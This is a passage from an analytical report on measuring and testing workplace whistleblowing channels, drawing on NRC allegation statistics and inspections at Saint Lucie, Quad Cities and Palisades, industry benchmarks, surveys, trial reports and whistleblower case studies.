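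The share of reports that an office substantiates depends on what it counts. The invented company's rate is 40 percent if it leaves out the five undecided reports, as NAVEX does, and 30 percent if it divides by all 20 closed reports. The rate also changes if the office counts concerns instead of reports, because one report may contain three concerns, only one of them true. A low rate can reflect weak reports or weak investigations. Exelon did not substantiate the allegation that guards were sleeping at Peach Bottom, although they were. A very high rate can also be a bad sign, because staff may be reporting only what they can prove. An engineer who reported the red deposits at Davis-Besse in 2000, for example, could not have proved that the steel underneath was corroding.

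A high share of anonymous reports can reflect distrust, but the share also depends on how people report. Among NAVEX's customers, the median was 71 percent for web reports, 50 percent for hotline calls and 3 percent for everything else, most of which people make in person. Logging more face-to-face reports therefore lowers the overall share even if trust stays the same. ASIC found a median of 0.75 reports per 100 staff at companies where at most a quarter of reports were anonymous, and 0.49 where more than three quarters were. Trust might well lead people both to report more and to give their names, but the two groups contained only nine and 12 companies.

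Time to close normally covers only the cases that have closed. If an office closes nine easy cases in 20 days each and leaves a hard one open for a year, its median is still 20 days. The age of the oldest serious case still open would be more useful to a director. A target for speed can also encourage investigators to dismiss reports. In ASIC's survey, companies that averaged less than three weeks substantiated 15 percent of reports, while the slower groups substantiated between 26 and 33 percent. Only four companies were that fast, so this is weak evidence at most.

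The share of serious reports that reach a decision maker is the measure closest to the channel's purpose, but companies seem to calculate it least. When ASIC asked companies what they tell senior management, 92 percent said they passed on the number of reports, 81 percent the outcomes of investigations, and 43 percent how long cases took. An executive could read "three safety concerns, one substantiated" every quarter and never learn that a test had failed. A report should count as reaching decision makers only if they had its original wording before they made the decision. The way the office rates reports can also inflate the share. If the invented company had rated only six reports as serious, and those six had reached a decision maker, its share would have been 100 percent. Asking an outsider to re-rate a sample of the "minor" reports would guard against this.

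The ratio of outside to inside reports indicates how far staff prefer to go around the company. Few people can calculate it accurately, because the company does not hear about every report to the regulator and the regulator does not see the company's files. The ratio can also rise for different reasons. With four outside reports and 24 inside reports, it is 0.17. It would rise to 0.5 if outside reports tripled to 12 or if inside reports fell to eight. The fall in inside reports is easier to miss, because the regulator still receives the same number of reports.

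### Industry benchmarks

Companies often want to know whether their figures are normal, but much of the available data comes from firms that sell reporting services. NAVEX's dataset covers 4,052 organisations with 77 million employees and 2.37 million reports. Safecall (2026), another vendor, publishes a smaller set. ASIC does not sell reporting services, but it relied on information companies gave about themselves and did not verify it.

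| | ASIC, year to June 2025 | NAVEX, 2025 | Safecall, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff | 0.22 (median) | 1.65 (median) | – |
| Share substantiated | 24% (average) | 44% (median) | – |
| Share anonymous | Over half | 55% | 56% |
| Time to close | 49 days (average) | 28 days (median) | – |

The shares of anonymous reports are similar, but the report rates differ by a factor of more than seven. The invented company's rate of 1.2 reports per 100 staff is lower than that of NAVEX's customers and much higher than that of ASIC's sample.

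Part of the gap comes from which organisations each dataset includes. NAVEX leaves out any organisation that received fewer than ten reports in the year, so a company with 500 employees needs at least two reports per 100 employees to be included. This excludes small companies with low reporting rates, which probably helps to explain why NAVEX's smallest organisations, those with up to 2,499 employees, had a median of 3.27, more than double that of any larger size group. ASIC included companies with few reports. NAVEX's customers have also chosen to pay for a reporting system, and NAVEX has a commercial interest in presenting a high volume of reports as healthy. However, Safecall sells a similar service, and ASIC quoted an earlier Safecall average of one report per 370 employees, or 0.27 per 100, close to ASIC's own median.

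Reporting rates also vary by industry. In ASIC's sample, mining companies had a median of about 1.4 reports per 100 staff, and healthcare companies 0.12. This gap probably reflects more than a difference in how much there is to report. Most organisations will learn more from comparing each department with its own earlier years than from any of these medians, as long as they keep counting in the same way.

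### Why a low count can mean safety or silence

The number of reports is the product of two things that nobody can observe directly:

reports = problems that staff notice × share of those problems that they report

Suppose staff at one plant notice four problems and report 50 percent of them, while staff at another notice 40 and report 5 percent. Both plants record two reports. If staff at the second plant then gain some trust in it and report 15 percent of the problems, its count triples to six. A director who treats the count as a measure of danger would think the second plant had become more dangerous, even though it had become safer.

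Thirty of the 134 companies in ASIC's survey, or 22 percent, received no reports. Most were small, but six had more than 2,500 employees. ASIC acknowledged that some of these companies might resolve problems early by other means, or have little to report. Its other results suggest that unreported problems are part of the explanation. Among companies with at least 5,000 employees, those that trained staff repeatedly on the channel had a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, compared with 0.05 for those that gave no training. Training is unlikely to create misconduct, so the difference probably reflects awareness and willingness to report. But companies that train their staff may also keep better records, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

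The largest study of this question, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), used NAVEX's data to analyse nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The records ran from 2004 to 2017, as Welch explained in Security Magazine. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines.

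Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the reporting system was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 9.1 percent less in total settlements. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do. The association was stronger over three years.

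Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpreted the link between more internal reports and fewer lawsuits as a sign that managers were dealing with problems early. This is plausible, but good management could produce the same pattern even if the reports achieved nothing. Imagine 100 well-run companies that each receive 20 reports and face two lawsuits, and 100 badly run ones that each receive ten reports and face four. More reports go with fewer lawsuits, yet adding reports at a badly run company might not reduce its lawsuits. The companies with more reports in the study also tended to be smaller, older and more profitable. Researchers can adjust for size, age and profit, but much less easily for the quality of management. Some managers may also have used early warnings to settle disputes privately, which would reduce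 lawsuits without fixing the cause.

All the companies in the data had a reporting system, so the study does not show what happens when a company introduces one. Lawsuits are also a poor proxy for the rare disasters that matter most at a reactor or an AI developer. The result is still evidence against treating a high count as a sign of trouble, because companies with more reports should then have faced more lawsuits. A company with many sites could test the causal claim by promoting its channel first at randomly chosen sites and comparing their outcomes with those at the other sites.

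### Allegations to the NRC

A rise in reports to a regulator is more worrying than a rise in internal reports, because it may mean that workers have given up on the company's own channels.

The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024 about reactors, users of nuclear materials, and their suppliers, down from 268 in 2023. The number of separate concerns in these allegations fell 12 percent. From 2020 to 2024, the agency substantiated an average of about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about materials. Both rates peaked in 2023, at 26 and 56 percent, and dropped to 18 and 39 percent in 2024, when some of the materials concerns were still open.

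The gap between reactor and materials concerns probably has more to do with what the concerns are about than with how much care people take. The largest categories of reactor concern are retaliation, deliberate wrongdoing and chilling effects, which all depend on what people were thinking. Materials concerns include radioactive products, such as gunsights, that the public finds for sale online, and an investigator can check those quite easily.

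The figure of 261 includes allegations from private citizens, suspicions raised by the NRC's own inspectors, and cases that companies reported about their own staff, so it isn't the number of whistleblowers either. Companies acting officially supplied 48 percent of all wrongdoing concerns in 2024. The NRC therefore looks only at onsite sources to learn about the climate inside a plant. These are current and former employees and contractors, plus anonymous reporters, whom it assumes to be workers. The site counts in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received* add up to 159 such allegations at operating reactors in 2024, 133 in 2025, and 54 in the first five months of 2026, about the same pace as in 2025.

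The NRC has published two versions of a table titled *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*, both covering operating reactors from January 2022 to June 2026. One lists 129 allegations and the other lists three. The longer one probably has the wrong title, because it matches the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*, which counts every allegation with at least one concern found true. If so, only about one substantiated allegation in 40 led to a formal violation, an order or a similar action. A company or regulator that publishes a "substantiated" rate should state whether it counts every allegation with a concern found true or only those that led to regulatory action.

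### The NRC's screening rule

Each year the NRC uses the number of onsite allegations to decide which reactor sites to review. It takes the median number per site, which was three in 2024, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the site's size, because more workers usually means more allegations. It reviews any site whose count is greater than the result.

| Site | Factor | Threshold in 2024 | Smallest count that triggers a review |
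|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, or fewer than 800 people | 2.25 | 6.75 | 7 |
| Two reactors, or 800 to 1,000 people | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Three reactors, or more than 1,000 people | 4.5 | 13.5 | 14 |

Two sites exceeded their thresholds, both with two reactors: Saint Lucie in Florida, with 20 allegations, and Quad Cities in Illinois, with 11.

### Saint Lucie

Saint Lucie had four onsite allegations in 2023. The number rose in each of the first three quarters of 2024 but not in the fourth. Three-fourths of the allegations came from company employees. Ten concerns were about a chilling effect, six about retaliation, and five about the program for fixing reported problems. Most involved the operations department, which runs the reactors, and one-fifth involved chemistry.

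In an inspection that ended on 28 June 2024, an NRC team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. The team concluded that these workers felt free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, although most were hesitant to use the employee concerns program. A safety culture specialist led a separate evaluation of operations, where about 75 interviews showed that senior managers had created a chilled work environment.

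Both findings may be right, because staff in one department can be frightened while those in others are relaxed. But 12 people from four departments is only about three from each, too few to rule out a problem in chemistry. Inspectors would have given the site a clean result if they had relied on those 12 interviews, but they found the right department by following the allegations.

The company's own records would have given a less complete picture. Its employee concerns program, like the NRC, had noticed more concerns from operations, but it had received no retaliation concerns, while the NRC had received six. Even if none of the six was true, a company that receives no retaliation concerns while its regulator receives several has reason to doubt its own channel.

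NRC inspectors returned in the week of 11 December 2024 to review the company's corrective actions, and again in the week of 17 March 2025. On the second visit they interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and studied independent assessments from November and February. They identified no new safety culture issues. The agency issued no chilling effect letters, which are formal requests for improvement, in 2024, so Saint Lucie did not receive one that year.

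Onsite allegations at Saint Lucie then fell to two in 2025, according to the NRC. Operators may trust their managers again, or they may have given up on raising concerns. The March interviews support the first explanation, but they took place before most of that year had passed.

### Quad Cities

Onsite allegations at Quad Cities rose from three in 2023 to 11 in 2024. Of the 11, eight came from employees, two from contractors and one from an anonymous reporter. They arrived steadily through the year, and security was the most common subject in the first and last quarters. Only one alleged a chilled work environment, and it was anonymous and too vague for the NRC to evaluate.

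In late 2024, inspectors held interviews and focus groups with 179 people from operations, engineering, radiation protection, maintenance and security, including first-line supervisors. They also interviewed the departments' managers and the head of the employee concerns program. They judged the site's work environment adequate and concluded that the company had addressed the findings from their August 2023 visit.

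The employee concerns program had also received more nuclear safety concerns in 2024 than in the previous year. Reports to the company and to the regulator therefore rose together, whereas at Saint Lucie one kind of concern went only to the regulator. This makes the inspectors' conclusion easier to believe, since workers who had given up on the company would probably not have brought it more safety concerns. The NRC substantiated at least one concern in seven of Saint Lucie's 2024 allegations but, as of May 2026, in none of those from Quad Cities. Onsite allegations at Quad Cities fell back to three in 2025.

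### How often chance would trigger a review

Some sites will exceed the threshold by luck. A Poisson model gives a rough idea of how often. It assumes that allegations arrive independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ a year, the chance of exactly *k* allegations is

P(*k*) = e^−λ × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

With an average of three, a two-reactor site has a 0.11 percent chance of receiving ten or more. A one-reactor site has a 3.4 percent chance of receiving seven or more, about 30 times as high. The NRC's 2024 list contains 56 sites, of which about 20 have one reactor and 32 have two. The expected number of chance alarms is therefore 20 × 0.034 + 32 × 0.0011, or about 0.7 a year, nearly all at one-reactor sites. That seems acceptable for a rule that costs so little to run.

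The model is too simple because it gives every site the same average, but some always have more workers, more construction or more disputes. At a two-reactor site that normally averages five allegations, the chance of ten or more is 3.2 percent. The model also treats allegations as independent, but one unpopular decision can lead several colleagues to contact the NRC in the same week. Both problems make the real counts vary more than the model predicts. It predicts about three sites with no allegations in 2024, and there were nine. In a Poisson model the variance equals the average, but the variance across the 56 sites was about ten, more than three times the average. Chance alarms therefore probably occur more than 0.7 times a year.

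A count can also be too high to be explained by chance without indicating a problem in the work environment. Under the model, Quad Cities had about a 0.03 percent chance of receiving 11 or more, so something had almost certainly changed there. But the inspectors did not find that fear explained the change. Workers may have had more to report or become more willing to report it. The formula can only identify an unusual count, so people have to investigate the cause.

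The thresholds also move with the industry median. When onsite allegations fell in 2025, the median dropped to two and the thresholds to 4.5, 6 and 9. Going by the number of reactors alone, Columbia, Hatch, Palisades, River Bend and Wolf Creek exceeded them. River Bend had five allegations, which would not have triggered a review in 2024. With medians this small, a change of one shifts every threshold by a third, so an average over several years would be steadier.

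### Sites that go silent

The rule picks out only sites whose allegations exceed a multiple of the median, so it can never pick out a site with no allegations, whether its workers are content or afraid. If the operators at Saint Lucie had been too frightened to contact even the NRC, the count would have been low and the rule would have missed the site.

The calculation also leaves out sites with no onsite allegations, which raises the threshold for reviewing the others. The 2024 median is three only if the nine sites without allegations are excluded. Including them lowers the median to two and the threshold for a two-reactor site from nine to six. Sequoyah, which had eight allegations, would then have qualified for a review, as would the one-reactor sites Columbia, Davis-Besse and Harris.

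The NRC's *Statistics on Allegations* explains that each category lists only licensees with allegations in that category, so plants without any are missing from its tables. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, had one onsite allegation between 2020 and 2024, and is missing from the onsite list for January 2022 to May 2026. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which covers other sources too, shows two allegations about Seabrook since 2022. Somebody had concerns about the plant, but nobody the NRC counts as an onsite source brought them to the agency. Cooper, in Nebraska, had two allegations in 2022, two in 2023 and none from any source after that, up to September 2026, possibly because it is a good place to work.

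A lower limit would help a little. At a site that averages three allegations a year, the model puts the chance of a year with none at 5 percent and the chance of two such years in a row at 0.25 percent, so two years without an allegation would justify a visit. At a site that averages one a year, it takes three years without an allegation to reach the same 5 percent, and by then the managers responsible may have moved on. The NRC can also notice trouble in other ways, such as by interviewing workers during routine inspections. These matter more than the count at a site with few allegations, because workers who will not file a report may still answer an inspector's questions.

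## Testing a channel with interviews, surveys and trial reports

To learn about problems that nobody reported, an organisation has to look for them. It can interview staff, survey them, send made-up trial reports through its own channel, or take a known incident and trace who knew about it beforehand. These methods fail in different ways. For instance, a trial report can reveal a dead phone line, but it can't show whether staff are afraid to report, because the person who sends it isn't risking their job.

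### Interviews under Inspection Procedure 93100

The NRC's method for checking whether workers are afraid to speak is Inspection Procedure 93100, which dates from 2011. Managers can order this inspection when allegations suggest a problem, when a site already has a known one, or when another inspection turns up an issue that the company missed. NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), a marked-up revision of the procedure, sets out these steps:

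1. Inspectors read the last 18 months of allegations, employee concerns and related problem reports. They look for signs of trouble such as heavy overtime, deferred repairs and supervisors who discourage questions.
2. They hold focus groups of 8 to 12 randomly chosen people from the same work group. One inspector leads and another takes notes. Supervisors meet separately.
3. They individually interview the people involved in the original concern, the managers above them, the head of the employee concerns program, and a few randomly chosen workers.
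4. They compare the answers with the records and with the company's own surveys, then publish a report that identifies nobody.

Inspectors aim to hear from 10 to 20 percent of each work group. Under the revision, they would select participants themselves from the site's organisation charts, so managers could not choose who attends. A focus group takes about an hour and an individual interview about 30 minutes. The NRC estimated 60 to 80 hours for the whole inspection, and the revision would lower the minimum to 40 hours.

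Many of the inspectors' questions are about other people, so a frightened worker can answer them without admitting that they kept quiet themselves. Inspectors ask whether the interviewee knows of a colleague who reported a problem and got a negative response, or of any remark that could discourage someone from raising a concern. They also ask how confident people are that the employee concerns program would protect their identity.

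Interviews can miss a small group. Suppose five people in a department of 40 are afraid to speak. If inspectors talk to eight people chosen at random, there is a 31 percent chance that they meet none of the five. With only four interviews, the chance is 57 percent. Frightened workers who are interviewed may not speak in front of colleagues, so inspectors give everyone a way to contact the inspectors privately.

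Like the screening rule, the procedure can miss a site where nobody complains, although a routine inspection every two years samples the climate for raising concerns. An NRC working group wanted to widen the procedure to cover all of safety culture so that the agency could encourage action before a plant's performance declined further. In May 2026 the NRC added guidance on using the procedure when inspectors find a safety culture issue while following up on a plant's weaker performance.

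### Palisades

Holtec International, the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, is trying to make it the first US reactor to restart after closing for decommissioning. The plant closed in 2022. An NRC table lists one allegation about the site in 2022, one in 2023, three in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026. According to a footnote, the table covers only allegations from onsite sources. It may include a few others, because it lists 21 allegations for Saint Lucie in 2024, one more than the NRC's separate onsite count.

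Much of the rise could reflect a larger workforce. In *Nuclear Reset*, a Holtec spokesperson told ABC57 that more than 2,000 people had been on site for over a year and a half. If 250 people had worked there in 2023, a figure invented for illustration, one allegation that year would be 0.4 per 100 people. Twelve allegations in nine months is a pace of 16 a year, or 0.8 per 100 people in a workforce of 2,000. The rate would have doubled while the count rose sixteenfold. Under the NRC's screening rule, a site with more than 1,000 people needed more than nine onsite allegations to qualify for a review in 2025, so the eight at Palisades would not have been enough.

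The NRC inspected anyway, prompted by its routine inspections and "other avenues". Three inspectors, including the manager of the agency's safety culture program, worked on the case from 20 July to 3 September 2026. The agency sent Holtec the results on 13 October in its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026). The inspectors found no violations, and most staff felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. But the inspectors concluded that two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, had a chilled work environment, where employees hesitated to use all the available routes.

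Neither department is among the six that the revised procedure suggests as a starting point (operations, maintenance, engineering, emergency planning, radiation protection and security), so inspectors who had kept to that list would have missed both. The procedure lets inspectors choose departments according to the issue, and this case is a good reason to do so.

According to the NRC, the plant's problem reports, employee concerns program and other sources had given management opportunities to identify the problem first, and any steps management had taken so far had not worked. People had therefore passed on at least some signs of trouble, but managers failed to recognise them or respond effectively.

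The NRC announced the result in a "chilling effect letter", a public letter in which the agency tells a company that a group of its workers appears reluctant to raise concerns and asks for a plan to fix that. The agency can send one without finding a violation. The letter to Holtec relied on the 1996 policy statement and the 2005 guidance, neither of which is binding, so its force probably comes from publicity and the prospect of more inspections.

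The NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the letter and to have an experienced independent organisation evaluate the work environment, with enough interviews or surveys to support meaningful conclusions. It asked for a plan within 30 days, by 12 November. The plan had to cover short-term measures, the evaluators' independence, whether other departments had the same problem, how Holtec would measure its corrective actions, and how well its existing reporting programs worked.

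Holtec continued with the restart. Loading had stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position in the reactor. The NRC approved a plan to retrieve it the day after sending the letter, and crews had recovered it by 22 October, as Combs (2026) reported in *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns*. By 30 November the fuel was loaded and the reactor was in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). That progress is no evidence either way about the two departments, and an evaluation that extends well beyond them would be a better sign.

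Opponents of the restart see the letter as part of a wider failure. NEIS, an Illinois group critical of nuclear power, called the NRC "seemingly co-opted" in *"Nuclear Amateur Hour" Results in Trifecta of Problems* (2026). It pointed to the tilted fuel and to the nine of 15 candidates who did not pass the reactor operator exam. In the same release, another group, Don't Waste Michigan, called the finding a "Worker Big Chill". Arnie Gundersen, a former nuclear executive who has served as an expert witness against the restart, complained to Congress that the agency had ignored or rebuffed his safety concerns for three years (Gundersen, *An Open Letter to the US Congress on the Current Crisis*, 2026).

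Most of this is about engineering, training and how the NRC treats outsiders, and it does not show that more workers were afraid than the inspectors found. The critics have a stronger case for doubting the agency's reassurance. The NRC wrote that the "isolated" problems would not adversely affect the restart, because supervisors and independent checks would catch mistakes. But it was also asking Holtec to find out whether the problem extended to other departments. It seems premature to call the problem isolated before Holtec has answered, particularly when one of the affected departments is quality assurance, which checks other people's work.

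### Surveys

A survey can reach everyone, including people whom no inspector would pick. The most useful questions ask what people did. Almost anyone will agree that they would report a serious danger, but fewer will invent a report they never made. A short survey could ask:

1. In the past 12 months, did you notice a problem at work that could have seriously hurt someone?
2. Thinking of the most recent one, did you tell anyone who could act on it? If so, whom?
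3. If you told nobody, what was the main reason? (A colleague had already reported it; I doubted anything would change; I feared the consequences; I was not sure it was serious; I did not know whom to tell.)
4. If you told someone, did you hear what happened next?

Survey answers give an estimate of how many of the problems that staff notice go unreported. In a hypothetical example, a company surveys all 2,000 staff and 1,200 reply.

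| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Noticed a serious problem | 180 |
| Told someone who could act | 117 |
| Told nobody, because a colleague had already reported it | 18 |
| Told nobody, and knew of no other report | 45 |

The unreported share is 45 ÷ 180, or 25 percent. Without the question about colleagues, it would have been 35 percent, because the 18 people with good reason to stay quiet would have been added to the 45. The estimate is a share of people's most recent problems, so if five people saw the same leak and ignored it, the leak counts five times. The estimate also leaves out dangers that nobody recognised.

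The 800 people who did not reply are a bigger difficulty, since someone too frightened to report a problem may also be too frightened to fill in a survey. If they noticed problems at the same rate as everyone else, 15 percent, they add 120 people who noticed a problem, for a total of 300. The unreported share could then be anywhere from 15 percent (45 ÷ 300), if all 120 reported what they saw, to 55 percent (165 ÷ 300), if none did. The usual margin of error for 180 answers is only about six percentage points either way, so a company that quotes it alone will greatly understate the uncertainty.

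An outside survey firm can narrow this range by recording who has replied separately from what they answered, then phoning a random sample of those who did not reply. A department where few people reply is worth visiting in any case.

People also need to believe that nobody can identify them. Companies often withhold results for groups of fewer than about ten, but subtraction can reveal the withheld figures. If the results show nine silent staff in a department of 30 and six in its team of 26, then three of the other four people kept quiet. To prevent this, the survey firm has to combine small teams or withhold a second figure. It should also keep written comments away from the employer, since their content can reveal the author.

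For a very sensitive question, the firm can use randomised response. Each person privately flips a coin. On heads they answer "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails they answer honestly. Nobody can then tell what any single "yes" means, but the firm can still estimate the true share:

share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 60 percent answer yes, the true share is about 20 percent. With 1,200 replies, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for a direct question. In a team of 40, it would be about 30 points, too wide for the answer to be useful. The method suits questions put to the whole company, and focus groups work better for small teams.

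A survey costs little money per person, but it takes each person about ten minutes. Staff who answer the same questions every year and see no change may stop answering.

### Trial reports

Interviews and surveys show what people think of a channel, but finding out whether it works takes a trial report. In the largest published test, *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent invented concerns to the hotlines of nearly 250 large US companies. About a fifth had some obstacle to reporting, and about 10 percent did not respond in time.

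Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, an earlier version of the paper, described the method in detail. Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 and wrote four concerns with advice from compliance officers:

- A city council member wants to use the company's car park for a child's school.
- A supervisor wants staff to hold back invoices.
- A photograph shows a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally.
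- A manager gives an important account to people who drink with the client, which disadvantages an employee who abstains for religious reasons.

Soltes submitted the concerns through web forms, or by email where a company had no form. He sent them in random order over two months and checked for an answer to each after two weeks. He called phone lines only to test whether they would take an anonymous report. In a pilot, operators had written down the same story so differently that the companies would not have received the same information.

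Soltes could test hotlines at 231 companies, and 49 of them had at least one obstacle. There were 53 obstacles in all, 43 of them on the web. The most common, with 20 cases, was a link to the general page of an outside hotline provider, whose staff would tell the caller to go back to their own company for the right address. Another 13 websites were incomplete or did not work. Emails to four addresses bounced, and two phone lines were disconnected. One company's "anonymous" address accepted messages only from staff email accounts. At another company, an employee told the caller it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an anonymous report.

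Companies did better once a concern had arrived. Of 638 concerns, 64 got no answer within two weeks or were closed without one. The average time to a first answer was 4.7 days. The quality of the answers is harder to judge. On the car park, 46 companies decided without asking for more information, splitting almost evenly between yes and no. Two companies sent the employee with the invoice concern to human resources, although the concern might have been about accounting fraud.

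These results may overstate how well companies in general perform, because large ones are more likely to have compliance staff. On the other hand, some companies may have given employees newer contact details than the public ones Soltes used. Soltes did not answer follow-up questions, so the study cannot show whether a company would have investigated properly. Still, companies could have found many of the failures by trying their own hotlines, which suggests that few had done so.

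A company can test more of its own process than an outsider can. For example, it can put a distinctive detail in a trial report, such as "60 of 200 tests crashed", and check whether the figure appears in the summary that reaches the board. One trial will expose a channel that fails every time, but finding an occasional failure may take several. If a channel loses one report in five at random, four trials have a 59 percent chance of catching at least one loss, and 12 trials have a 93 percent chance.

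### Ethics and announcement of trial reports

Trial reports involve deception, and real people spend time on them. Soltes's university decided that the study was not human subjects research because the concerns went to companies rather than individuals. This distinction is rather thin, since somebody had to read each concern. The university's lawyers also worried about liability for misrepresentation. Soltes therefore phrased the concerns as questions about what to do, gave too little detail for a costly investigation, did not prolong the exchanges and agreed not to name the companies.

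An employer can avoid much of the deception by announcing the program without giving the dates. The notice might read:

> An outside tester will send invented reports through our channels about once a month. None will accuse a real person. We ask you to treat every report as real. The tester will tell the concerns office about each test within ten working days, and we will publish the results without naming the staff who handled the test reports.

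The main danger is that someone dismisses a genuine warning as a test. The tester should therefore give a sealed copy of each trial report to a director outside the reporting chain before sending it. If a report seems urgent, the office can ask that director whether it is real, but should act on it until the director answers. The director can also stop a trial before it leads to an expensive shutdown or a search of someone's files. Trial reports should never go to a regulator or an emergency line without its agreement, because they could delay help for someone else.

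Staff who handle reports may resent the tests, especially if managers use the results to punish individuals. Scoring the process instead is fairer and more useful, because a disconnected phone line, for example, is seldom the fault of the person assigned to answer it.

### Tracing an incident backwards

In back-tracing, an investigator starts from an incident and works out who knew about the danger, when they knew, and where the warning stopped. The investigator collects the records first, then interviews everyone who could have seen the problem, because the records contain only the warnings that somebody wrote down. The Davis-Besse investigators did much of this, and an organisation can also do it for near misses.

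Here is an invented example, in which a gas alarm fails to sound during a leak on 10 June.

| Date | What the investigator finds | What happened to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Two technicians notice that the alarm responds slowly. One tells nobody | One person stays silent |
| 5 March | The other tells a supervisor, who writes "alarm due for service" | The record omits the fault |
| 20 April | A maintenance manager postpones the service until July | The manager decides without knowing of the fault |

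The trace shows that the warning lost its meaning on 5 March, which an investigator who looked only at the last decision would miss, blaming the maintenance manager instead. Requiring supervisors to record the reporter's own words would therefore probably do more good than a reprimand. The trace also identifies the technician who told nobody, and who can explain why.

Hindsight is the main weakness of this method. After a leak, "alarm due for service" looks like an obvious clue, but the manager may have read 400 similar notes that spring. The investigator should read a sample of the other notes and judge whether anyone could have picked out the alarm note at the time. People may also hide what they knew if they expect punishment, so the company should decide before the interviews how it will use their answers.

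Several traces together can roughly check the survey. If staff knew of the danger before seven out of ten incidents, and in three of those seven nobody told anyone who could act, the unreported share is 3 ÷ 7, or 43 percent. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and they include only dangers that caused harm or nearly did. But a company whose survey gave 5 percent would have reason to doubt that figure.

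### A yearly schedule for 2,000 staff

The schedule below is for an organisation with 20 departments of about 100 people each. The hours are rough assumptions and include preparation and writing up.

| When | What to do | Testers' hours | Other staff's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | Send one trial report, rotating between web, phone and email | 36 | 24 |
| January | Survey everyone, with 1,200 replies expected | 80 | 200 |
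| March and April | Hold one focus group of ten in each of ten departments, plus 20 individual interviews | 90 | 110 |
| After an incident or near miss, about three times a year | Trace the warning backwards | 120 | 30 |
| Total | | 326 | 364 |

That comes to 690 hours, or about 21 minutes per employee per year. The survey runs before the focus groups so that its results can help choose the departments. Five of the ten should be those with the lowest response rates or the highest unreported shares. The tester should pick the other five at random from departments not visited the year before, because staff in a department with reassuring survey results may only have learned which answers to give.

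The NRC's range for a department of 100 starts at ten people. If anyone in a focus group describes retaliation or a concern that managers dismissed, the testers should hold a second group in that department and interview people individually. An outside firm should run the focus groups and the survey and report to the board committee that oversees the channel, because the concerns office should not judge whether staff trust it. The office can still fix practical faults itself, such as a broken web form.

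## Why staff distrust reporting channels and what reduces it

If a survey shows that many employees saw a danger and told nobody who could act, the employer's response should depend on why they didn't. People who expect to lose their jobs need a different remedy from people who expect nothing to change, and posters advertising the hotline will help neither group.

### Five causes of distrust

| Cause | What an employee might think | Remedies |
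|---|---|---|
| Expected retaliation | "My next appraisal will suffer" | Checks on reporters' later treatment, penalties for retaliators, pay during a dispute |
| Expected inaction | "They knew last year and did nothing" | Feedback to reporters, published outcomes |
| A recipient who serves the company | "Their lawyer works for them" | Independent advice, outside oversight |
| Leaks of identity | "My manager will find out it was me" | Strict limits on who can open case files, an anonymous route |
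| Ignorance of the channel | "I don't know whom to call" | Training, notices |

Many people have more than one reason for staying quiet, so a sound remedy can appear to fail. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about fear and futility, that an employee speaks only if the chance of action times 10 is greater than the chance of retaliation times 30. She thinks action is 10 percent likely and retaliation 20 percent likely, which gives 1 against 6. If the company halves the risk of retaliation, the figures become 1 and 3. If it instead raises the chance of action to 50 percent, they become 5 and 6, so she stays quiet in both cases. She speaks only if the company does both and she believes it, which gives 5 against 3. A company that tried one remedy for a year and counted the reports might wrongly conclude that the remedy was useless.

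### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what whistleblowers feared and what happened to them. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes researching each case, mainly from interviews and news reports.

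Many of the results are ranges because the sources often left a question open. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the higher figure also includes all the unclear ones.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
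| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Had to overcome social pressure | 47–77% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |

Doubt that anyone would act was about as common as fear of retaliation. Only 17 cases had clear evidence on whether staff had this doubt, and in 12 of them they did. A program that addresses only retaliation may therefore miss much of the problem.

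The shift from internal to external recipients suggests that many of these people first reported to their employer and then gave up on it. Beri and Baker note that other research has found the same pattern. However, an employee whose manager quickly fixes the problem has no reason to report it elsewhere and is unlikely to appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

The same bias affects the retaliation figure. If 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation, the true rate is 20 percent. But if 6 percent of those 200 cases become well known, because a dismissal makes a better story, and only 1 percent of the other 800 do, the well-known cases will include 12 people who suffered retaliation and eight who did not, a rate of 60 percent.

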